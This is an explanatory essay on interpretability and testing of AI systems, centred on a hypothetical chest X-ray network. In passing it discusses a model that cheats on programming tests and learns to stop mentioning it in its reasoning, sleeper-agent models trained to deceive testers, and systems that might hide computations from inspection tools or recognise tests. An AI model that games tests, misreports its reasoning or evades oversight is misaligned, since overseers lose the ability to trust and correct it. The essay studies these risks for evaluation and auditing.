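A saliency map that highlights edges regardless of the network's weights would highlight the edge of a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and would reassure the radiologist even if the network ignored that edge. Randomising the weights reveals the problem, because the map stays much the same. But a map that passes this test has only been shown to depend on the weights in some way, and may still highlight the wrong part of the image.

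### Finding and altering the parts inside

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains behaviour by finding and altering computations inside the network. Barez and colleagues require researchers to work with internal parts, such as units, layers or weights, and to establish cause and effect by intervening on them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also require an explanation to be falsifiable, meaning that some result could show it to be wrong.

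An intervention is needed because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Suppose engineers train a small second program, called a probe, to predict from the numbers in layer 30 whether the patient was standing or lying down, and it is right 98 per cent of the time. Layer 30 contains that information, but the later layers may not use it. To find out, the engineers would have to alter the information inside the network and see whether the score changes.

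Much of the work concerns *circuits*, parts of a network said to carry out a particular behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into two strategies. In one, researchers look for a circuit that behaves like the whole network and then work out what its units represent. In the other, they start with a guess about the algorithm and look for places in the network that might implement it.

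Researchers who start with the circuit can delete everything outside it, run what remains, and count how often the answer changes. The *circuit error* is

error = 1 − (1/|*X*|) Σ **1**[*S*(*x*) = *g*(*x*)]

where *X* is the set of test inputs, |*X*| is their number, *g*(*x*) is the whole network's output for input *x*, and *S*(*x*) is the circuit's. The sum runs over all the inputs, and **1**[…] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. If a circuit in the X-ray network agrees with the whole on 4,850 of the 5,000 test images, its error is 1 − 0.97 = 0.03.

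A low error can be misleading. The network left 4,315 of the test images unflagged, so a circuit that never flags anything would agree with it on all of them and have an error of only 0.137. Researchers therefore need to know which images the circuit gets wrong as well as how many. The formula compares the circuit only with the network, not with the radiologists' labels. A circuit with zero error reproduces all of the network's mistakes, so even a perfectly faithful explanation does not by itself show that the network is good.

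Researchers who start with a proposed algorithm test it by swapping internal states between inputs. Suppose they think that the network computes whether there is a line and whether markings are missing, and flags the X-ray if both are true. They also think that twelve particular units represent the line. They run the network on an X-ray with no line and record the values of those units. Then they run it on an X-ray of a collapsed lung, but overwrite the twelve units with the recorded values. If they are right, the network should now leave the X-ray unflagged, as if there were no line.

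Repeating this with many pairs of X-rays gives the *intervention interchange accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. If 930 of 1,000 swaps match, the accuracy is 0.93. This test is more demanding than switching the units off, which might show that they matter but not what they represent. A perfect score of 1 requires every possible swap to match, but in large networks researchers can only try a sample. Unless they can certify the circuit mathematically, a high score doesn't establish what happens on the inputs they didn't try.

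### One small network with 45,702 explanations

Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation would pass these tests. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, giving it eighteen connections, few enough for a computer to try every possible circuit.

A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. It could instead check whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods always give the same outputs, but their intermediate steps differ. An engineer who asks how the network computes XOR wants to know which steps it uses.

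The researchers started with circuits. They ran each one alone and found 85 that matched the whole network perfectly. For each, they listed every way of reading its units as logic gates that fitted the units' actual values. This gave 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

One unit can have several readings. Suppose a unit's value is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.4 when one is on, and 1.1 when both are on. If we count any value above 0.2 as "on", the unit is on when at least one input is on. If we count only values above 0.8, it is on only when both inputs are. Both readings fit the data, and the number of possible readings multiplies with each additional unit.

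The researchers then started with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched all the groups of units for ways to map them onto the network. They found 159 mappings that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm. Together with the 45,543 readings, this made 45,702 explanations of one small network, most of them incompatible with one another.

An engineer who found only one of the 85 circuits and gave it a sensible reading would have a perfect test result. That result would show that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the network produces it this way. Méloux and colleagues found that different algorithms passed the same tests. They also count two explanations as incompatible when both place the same algorithm in different units, but this is easier to dismiss because one might call it redundancy rather than conflict.

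Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation, and the researchers doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a rival explanation. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations that the circuit-first search found rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in that comparison had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

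These are toy networks on toy tasks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently. They also tested a somewhat bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They think anyone who believes the problem disappears at larger scales has to show why. That seems fair, though their evidence doesn't show how many explanations the X-ray network would have.

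They also offer a pragmatic reply to their own result. If people want an explanation in order to predict or control a network, it may not matter that other explanations would work equally well. Physicists work with two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. An engineer who can reliably prevent a false flag by adjusting three units has a useful explanation, even if another engineer could do the same with three different units. A radiologist who wants to know whether the network really looks for the line has more reason to care which explanation is true. For that purpose, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring researchers to account for the parts they left out, or testing each explanation in several independent ways.

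Research groups are similarly divided. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems directly. Barez and colleagues describe others who still want a complete causal account, even if producing one takes a lot of resources. Their survey favors neither approach, but it finds that much of the field assumes, largely without testing, that understanding a network's mechanisms makes it safer. It names better evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the most pressing open problems.

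### Whether single neurons have one job

A complete account would be much easier if each unit, or neuron, had its own meaning, but for years most researchers thought it didn't. One famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory, *superposition*, was that networks with more concepts than neurons represent unrelated concepts using the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixture into cleaner features, and studied those instead. Because the second network only approximates the first, they also have to ask whether its features are faithful to the original network.

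Several findings in 2026 supported a return to explaining networks in terms of their neurons. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as compact as circuits made of a sparse autoencoder's features. In October, Nick Cammarata argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the field's classic evidence. Cammarata, who works at the company Goodfire and helped produce that evidence, now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

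Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Roughly 90 per cent of these outputs have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Neurons often seem to have unrelated jobs because during training they start with one idea and extend to others connected to it. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job, and calls the essay's thesis a working hypothesis.

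A follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested descriptions of neurons in a related model. Given only a short description of a neuron, a second AI model could tell passages the neuron responds to from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because a description as vague as "sport" might pass it. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong responses with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired. The researchers conclude that most neurons have one dominant role, but some have several.

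Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in an Anthropic programme, studied what neurons add to a model's output rather than what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in a Llama model responds to a question about password cracking and to another about the author of a Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

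A network can be hard to explain even if each of its neurons is easy to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each step to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons. Explaining one of its outputs might therefore require describing far more neurons.

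Other researchers doubt Cammarata's optimism. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be right, because knowing what a neuron responds to is a small part of knowing what the network does with it. The new results come from language models and general image networks, so the X-ray company would have to audit its own network before claiming that its neurons are equally clear.

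### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Unlike the X-ray network, language models can supply a written explanation, and many now write out their reasoning before giving an answer. They produce text one small piece at a time, and everything written so far is part of the input for the next piece, so the reasoning can help to determine the answer. But each piece also depends on billions of calculations that don't appear in the text, and nothing in those calculations guarantees that the written reasoning describes them.

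We can test a model's written account of its reasoning by changing the input and checking whether the account reflects the change. Suppose a doctor gives a language model the written findings from an X-ray and asks whether the patient has a collapsed lung. The doctor then repeats the question with a note that a senior colleague thinks so. If the model reliably answers "no" without the note and "yes" with it, the note made the difference. A written account that discusses only the lung's edge is unfaithful, even if everything it says about the lung is correct. The doctor could also delete a step from the reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the answer never changes, that step probably wasn't needed.

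Training could also make written reasoning less faithful. Suppose a language model sometimes passes a programming test by copying the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem, and its developer penalises it whenever its written reasoning mentions this. Training adjusts the weights to lower the penalty, which can happen if the model stops copying answers or if it just stops mentioning it. The reasoning may then look cleaner even though the model cheats as often as before. Outsiders can't tell from the text whether training ever rewarded or penalised it, so anyone who wants to rely on a model's written reasoning would need to ask the developer.

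## Why a correct account of the mechanism may not show that the network is good

Suppose the engineers' explanation of the X-ray network has passed every test of faithfulness. The network detects a thin line inside the chest wall, checks for lung markings beyond it, and raises the score when it finds the line without the markings. A radiologist will probably conclude from this that the network is good at finding collapsed lungs. That conclusion also requires that nothing else in the network has much effect on the score, that the method is sound, and that the network applies it accurately enough to the hospital's patients. Even then, the explanation helps radiologists read X-rays only if it makes them better at telling the network's correct flags from its wrong ones.

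### What the explanation leaves out

An explanation can be correct about the parts it covers but omit the part that causes the errors. Suppose the company got its X-rays from a hospital whose portable machine prints a small "P" in the corner of each image. Staff there use the portable machine for the sickest patients, who have collapsed lungs more often, so some units in the network learned to raise the score when they detect a "P". The "P" is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but not in general. At a hospital that prints "P" on every X-ray, these units would cause many false flags. Engineers who looked for the units that detect the line could describe them perfectly and still miss the ones that detect the letter.

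Barez and colleagues give a similar example about language models. A team reports that it found no circuit for deceiving users, but it examined only 30 per cent of the network's computations, so such a circuit may be in the other 70 per cent. Starting with the most suspicious parts doesn't solve the problem, because a part with a harmless description can still contribute to deception. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to state how much they examined. A team that found nothing among the connections with the top tenth of attribution scores should report only that, rather than claim that the circuit doesn't exist.

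Researchers have missed parts of the mechanism even when they studied small networks closely. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining things such as successive rotations of a shape. One team explained in 2023 how these networks work. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. An explanation may therefore be incomplete even when it looks finished, which is a separate problem from many rival explanations passing the same tests.

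### Whether the mechanism is a good one

Radiologists can approve of a network that looks for the thin line because they already know what a collapsed lung looks like. In other tasks, people may understand exactly what a model does and still not know whether that is a good way to do the task.

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one model was a list of readable rules, and that one rule predicted a lower risk of dying for patients with asthma. The rule was correct for the patients in the data, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. But a hospital that used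 the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatic patients home, without the intensive care that had kept their death rate low.

The researchers recognised the rule as dangerous because they knew from medicine that asthma makes pneumonia worse. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on data from 14,199 patients. It describes each patient with 46 facts, *x*₁ to *x*₄₆, and adds up a separate contribution from each:

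risk score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₄₆(*x*₄₆) + ten terms for pairs of facts

Anyone can plot each contribution as a graph, so 56 graphs show the whole model. The asthma pattern appeared again. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that, as with asthma, the cause was earlier and more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before removing either term. They knew exactly how the model used chest pain but still needed other evidence to decide whether that was a mistake.

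The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that the asthma rule is correct for predicting which patients are most likely to die under the care a hospital already gives. The hospital could use such a model to find patients who need more than the usual treatment. London argues that people should work out which decisions the data can support, and use the model only for those. Quality means fitness for a stated use, so a description of the mechanism can't show whether a model is good until somebody has stated the use.

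When the task involves values, a correct account of the mechanism shows even less about whether the network is good. Barez and colleagues note that engineers who understand the circuit behind a language model's refusals can audit and alter it. But the circuit contains no information about which requests the model ought to refuse.

### Sensible mechanisms with bad results

London's main argument is a comparison with medicine, where treatments often work before anyone understands why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also badly misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

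In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the 1980s, drugs did what their designers intended and still harmed patients. Some people have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors expected that suppressing these would prevent sudden deaths. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed the irregular beats in each patient, then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo. According to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs encainide and flecainide (8.3 per cent) died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

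The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, as the doctors had believed, but the doctors were wrong to infer that patients would live longer. The researchers could not explain why so many patients had died. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer use treatments designed solely to suppress these beats.

It is probably true that the doctors knew only one link in a long causal chain, and that a full account of the drugs' effects would have predicted the deaths. This doesn't help the hospital much, because explanations of large networks also tend to cover only a few links. However, engineers can rerun a network on as many images as they like and alter any part of it, which doctors can't do with a patient's heart. Engineers therefore have better opportunities to discover side effects, if they look for them.

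The X-ray network could have a sensible mechanism and still perform badly. A fold of skin can leave a line on an X-ray that resembles the edge of a collapsed lung, and the real edge can be very faint. A network that looks for a line with no markings beyond it might therefore flag many skin folds and miss many faint edges. The engineers' explanation would be equally true of a network that finds 460 of 500 collapsed lungs and of one that finds 300. They could measure how often the units that detect the line are right, but they would then be testing the reliability of part of the network. A mathematical proof can sometimes derive a guaranteed level of performance from the mechanism, but an ordinary explanation can't.

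London concludes that accuracy should come first in medicine, because choosing a less accurate model that people can understand puts patients at risk. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of a benefit that makes up for the risk. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against this charge.

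The pneumonia research partly supports both sides. Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. In one of the 1990s datasets, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression, a simpler method, had 0.77. The researchers gave up a good deal of accuracy by choosing logistic regression, because they wanted a model they could read and correct. On the other 1990s dataset, which had 14,199 patients, the newer readable model scored 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read. London's objection doesn't apply where a readable model is as accurate as the alternatives.

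### Explanations that don't improve judgement

Explanations can serve as evidence about a network. Hospitals also use them to help staff decide when to follow the network's output, but experiments show that they often fail to help.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people, over four experiments, to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some people saw a model that used two facts about each apartment, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group saw the model's formula, while for the other half the model was a black box. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

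People who saw the simple formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the black box that used eight facts, although most would have done better by following the model more closely.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the formula, which included this figure, corrected the prediction less than people who saw a black box. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, had the same result.

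Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked unusual apartments. Their later experiments support this. When participants had to estimate every price before they saw the model, those with the formula became better at correcting the model's mistakes. When the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. So the problem may be less the explanations themselves than when and how people see them. A hospital could hide the network's heat map until the radiologist has recorded a first impression of the image.

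Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the system had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Seeing the two conclusions agree made people follow the advice more often, while seeing them disagree made no difference to what they did. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time in both cases, so agreement was no reason for extra trust.

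Written explanations made participants more accurate in this experiment by making them follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. If the system is right three times out of four and a person alone does worse, following it more often will raise the person's score even if they get no better at spotting its errors. If the system were usually wrong, following it more often would lower the score. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's decisions but adding explanations brought no further improvement.

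The effect of explanations may depend on the user's expertise. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested explanations of AI advice on tutoring decisions and found a modest benefit, though in most conditions people working with the AI still did worse than the AI alone, which was right 80 per cent of the time. Novices followed the advice more readily, which made them more accurate overall but more likely to be misled when the AI was wrong. Results from apartment buyers and tutors may not apply to radiologists, and *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians who work with AI more accurate. To find out, a hospital can measure whether its own radiologists catch more wrong flags with the explanation than without it, since asking them whether they find it helpful won't answer the question.

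### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Inspection is still useful, because finding one bad mechanism with a large effect can be enough to show that a network is unfit for its intended use. Showing that the network is fit requires showing that all its influential parts are sound.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and investigated them. The 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 X-rays of other patients came from a single US hospital. Anything that distinguished the two collections, such as the style of the lettering, therefore also predicted the disease. The networks had an AUC of 0.99 on new images from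 the same collections, but only 0.76 on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Since guessing gives 0.5, they had lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

To find out why, the researchers drew saliency maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the edges of the image or the markers that show the patient's left or right side. Because such maps can mislead, the researchers also edited the images. In one X-ray of a patient with COVID-19, they replaced the side marker with one from an X-ray of a patient without the disease. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell from about 22,000:1 to about 79:1, a significantly larger change than they got by swapping random patches of the same size. No radiologist would think that the style of a side marker has anything to do with COVID-19, so recognizing this error didn't require a full theory of the network.

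A map that highlighted the lungs could also have been accurate, since there was evidence that such networks can learn genuine signs of the disease. If DeGrave and colleagues had examined only a few of those maps, they would have explained part of the network correctly but been misled about the network as a whole.

Their inspection also revealed shortcuts that a test at another hospital could miss. In both the American and the Spanish collections, patients with COVID-19 were positioned differently in the image from those without it, so a network that relied on position would look accurate in both places. The researchers concluded that testing on outside data may not be enough to detect a network that relies on shortcuts.

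The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s were in a weaker position because they could not read their neural network. They found the asthma rule in the readable model, which was trained on the same data, and inferred that the network had learned it too. They knew several ways to correct that rule, but they rejected the network because it might have learned other dangerous patterns, for example about pregnant women, that they had no means of finding.

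Inspectors who find a fault still have to show that it matters. A shortcut that changes the score from 0.83 to 0.82 will rarely change whether the network raises a flag. Even a network with a serious fault may do better than whatever the hospital would use instead. Only comparing the results of the two can show whether it does.

### What a clean inspection is worth

The more often an inspection method finds the flaws that exist, the more a clean report should reassure a hospital. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 networks like this one have a serious hidden flaw, and that the inspection never reports a flaw in a sound network. If it finds half of the flaws, 900 sound networks and 50 flawed ones pass, so the chance that a network with a clean report is flawed is 50 in 950, or about 5.3 per cent. If it finds 90 per cent of the flaws, only 10 flawed networks pass, and the chance falls to about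 1.1 per cent.

In general, if *p* is the chance of a flaw before the inspection and *d* is the share of flaws that the method finds, then

chance of a flaw after a clean inspection = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

| Share of flaws found | Chance of a flaw, starting from 10% | Chance of a flaw, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% | 41% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
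| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The first row fits the team that examined 30 per cent of a network, if a flaw is equally likely to be anywhere in it and the team recognises any flaw it sees. If the team finds none, the chance of a flaw falls only from 10 per cent to about 7. The last column would suit a network whose training data make shortcuts likely, as the COVID-19 collections did. Even if a method that finds nine flaws in ten finds nothing in such a network, the chance of a flaw is still about one in eleven.

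The assumption that there are no false alarms matters most when the inspection reports a flaw. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 networks are flawed, and that the inspection detects half of these but also wrongly reports a flaw in 5 per cent of the sound networks. It then reports 95 networks, of which 45 are sound, so a report is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Inspection is good at refuting claims of quality only if somebody checks what it finds, as DeGrave and colleagues did by editing the images.

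### Testing the inspectors

The value of *d* has to be measured, since a method's description doesn't reveal it. One way is to plant flaws and see whether auditors find them. The X-ray company could train 40 copies of its network. Before training 20 of them, it would add a small mark to most of the training images that show a collapsed lung, so that these copies learn to rely on the mark. Auditors who don't know which copies are flawed would then inspect all 40. If they identify 18 of the 20 flawed copies and wrongly flag one of the others, the estimated detection rate is 90 per cent and the estimated false alarm rate is 5 per cent.

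Twenty flaws are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Finding 18 of the 20 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 68 to 99 per cent for the true rate. Ignoring false alarms, a clean inspection could therefore lower a 10 per cent chance of a flaw to anywhere between 3.4 and 0.1 per cent. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. For example, a mark in the corner is easier to notice than a habit of relying on how the patient stands. Barez and colleagues name the share of flaws found and the use of real cases when they list what matters most in auditing.

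Researchers have run experiments of this kind on language models. Barez and colleagues describe *sleeper agents*, models deliberately trained to behave deceptively in a way that standard behavioural tests don't reveal. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that they could detect this hidden behaviour from the models' internal activity.

Developers have begun to use AI agents to audit other models. These agents choose their own experiments, and some can also use internal tools, such as a language model that answers questions about the audited model's internal activity. According to Barez and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues found in 2026 that current tools of this type gave these agents no clear gains over studying inputs and outputs alone. Success with sleeper agents therefore doesn't show that internal tools generally improve an audit.

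Inspectors often examine a simplified stand-in for the network, such as a sparse autoencoder. Barez and colleagues warn that a stand-in may produce the same outputs by a different method. Inspectors could therefore miss a circuit for deception in the network, or find circuits in the stand-in that the network doesn't have. Their survey suggests testing whether matching changes to the stand-in and the network have matching effects, as researchers do when they test a proposed algorithm.

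In the pneumonia case, the readable rules that stood in for the neural network exposed the asthma problem, but a stand-in can miss other problems. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference summary, reports that the network had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk. Nobody suspected this in the 1990s because the rules didn't include either condition. Researchers discovered it only when they saw the newer readable model.

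### Internal evidence alongside tests

Some researchers hoped that internal evidence would eventually be good enough to rely on alone, especially for AI systems that might deceive their testers. They argued that a deceptive system can give the answers its testers want, but that faking its own computations would be much harder. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once accepted this argument but rejected it in a 2025 essay. Nanda expects that neither internal nor behavioural methods will provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people.

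Nanda's reasons are similar to the problems above. Current methods miss things, and researchers can't easily tell how much, because they have no independent record of what the network computes. Networks also seem to contain many messy, special-purpose rules alongside their clearer structure. Proving that something is absent would require understanding nearly all of this, and a capable system might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools don't detect them. Behavioural tests have serious weaknesses too, since models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. But Nanda thinks that people who see those weaknesses have been too lenient about similar ones in interpretability.

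By the formula above, an inspection has to find about 99.1 per cent of flaws to lower a 10 per cent chance of a flaw to one in a thousand. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it does, auditors would have to find more than 330 planted flaws in a row, and natural flaws would have to be no harder to find than planted ones.

Nanda holds this view with some caution, because it is a forecast about research, and large numbers of AI systems might find methods that people have not. One reply to the essay was that somebody who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Sceptics answered that existing explanations covered only tiny parts of models, and accounted for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of even those parts.

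Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one layer of defence among several. Internal evidence fails for different reasons from behavioural tests, so it can catch some of what they miss even if it is no more accurate. It can also improve the tests, because researchers who can alter a model's internal activity so that it no longer treats a situation as a test may see more accurately how it behaves outside tests. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises evaluations, where a simple method of steering the model's internal activity worked better than more complex ones.

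A second check adds less the more its failures overlap with those of the first. Suppose the X-ray company's tests and an inspection each find half of all serious flaws. If the two fail independently, only a quarter of flaws escape both, and two clean results lower a 10 per cent chance of a flaw to about 2.7 per cent. If the inspection finds only flaws that the tests also find, the chance stays at 5.3 per cent, the same as after clean tests alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a similar problem for people who combine their own judgement with an AI's. It shows that people who treat overlapping evidence as independent can make worse decisions with the AI's help than without it.

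If the company's tests and its inspection both use X-rays from the same hospital, they are likely to miss the same problems. Engineers who study the network only on those images may dismiss the "P" in the corner as background, and the tests don't show whether the network relies on it. The engineers would learn more by editing the letter out and checking whether the scores change.

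## What a test record shows and when it misleads

A hospital can also judge the X-ray network by its results, without knowing how it works. In the company's test, the network flagged 460 of the 500 X-rays that showed a collapsed lung and 225 of the 4,500 that didn't. Those X-rays came from patients elsewhere, so the hospital needs reasons to think the network will do about as well on its own patients.

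### From test results to a claim of reliability

The company first has to define the task precisely enough that two people would agree on whether the network read an X-ray correctly. "Finds collapsed lungs" is too vague, because a network that finds every large collapse may miss half of the small ones, and an error rate counts a missed large collapse the same as a missed small one. The test images should then be a random sample of the X-rays the network will read in hospitals, and the correct answers should come from a source more trustworthy than the network.

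If these conditions hold, and nobody used the test images to develop the network, the share of those images the network gets right is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on future cases from the same population. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, point out that this guarantee applies before anyone draws the sample. The company may still get a badly misleading sample, though this is unlikely.

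The fewer cases a test includes, the further off its estimate is likely to be. With 500 collapsed lungs, the network's detection rate of 92 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 89 to 94 per cent. If only 40 of those 500 patients were lying down and the network detected the collapsed lung in 37 of them, the interval for such patients runs from about 80 to 97 per cent. An intensive care unit, where most patients lie down, therefore has much weaker evidence than the overall figure suggests.

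### Tests without a single failure

Suppose a firm tests its network on 300 collapsed lungs and the network misses none. A network that misses one in 1,000 would also pass this test about 74 per cent of the time, so the result doesn't show that the network never misses. To find out what it does show, let *p* be the true miss rate and *n* the number of independent cases. The chance of getting through all of them without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the miss rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

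(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

| Cases without a failure | Exact upper limit | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% |

The firm has shown that its network misses fewer than about 1 in 100 collapsed lungs. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000, the firm would need to test it on about 30,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs without a miss. If one X-ray in ten shows a collapse, radiologists would have to label about 300,000 X-rays to find that many. A single miss in *n* collapsed lungs raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the firm would then need about 47,000 collapsed lungs.

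The cases must also be independent. Ten X-rays of the same patient are likely to be similarly easy or hard, so 30,000 images of 3,000 patients may provide little more evidence than 3,000 images of different patients. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives statistical limits for AI agents attempting multi-step tasks, some of them dangerous. It warns that these limits depend on assumptions that audits don't test, and can change substantially if the assumptions change.

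A 95 per cent limit also doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is lower. That chance depends on what the hospital had reason to believe beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated it for an observer who starts with no information about a program's failure rate. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further *t* hours without one is

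*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, such an observer should give the program a 50% chance of running for the next 1,000 hours without one, and only a 10% chance for the next 9,000.

Clean results are much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers AdvBench, a set of 520 requests that try to get a language model to produce something harmful. Suppose we think it equally likely that the model gives harmful answers to 1 in 100 such requests or to 1 in 200. If it gives none in 520, the chance of the higher rate falls from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same clean result lowers the chance of the higher rate only to about 44 per cent. In this second case, a single harmful answer would be stronger evidence than a perfect score.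 Kaur, who works for a security company, rejects the view that such tests are nearly worthless, and wants developers to calculate beforehand which claims a test could support.

### Failure rates too low to test

For a system that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of cases. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit on λ of about 3/*T*. Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this requirement, at the same confidence level, would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

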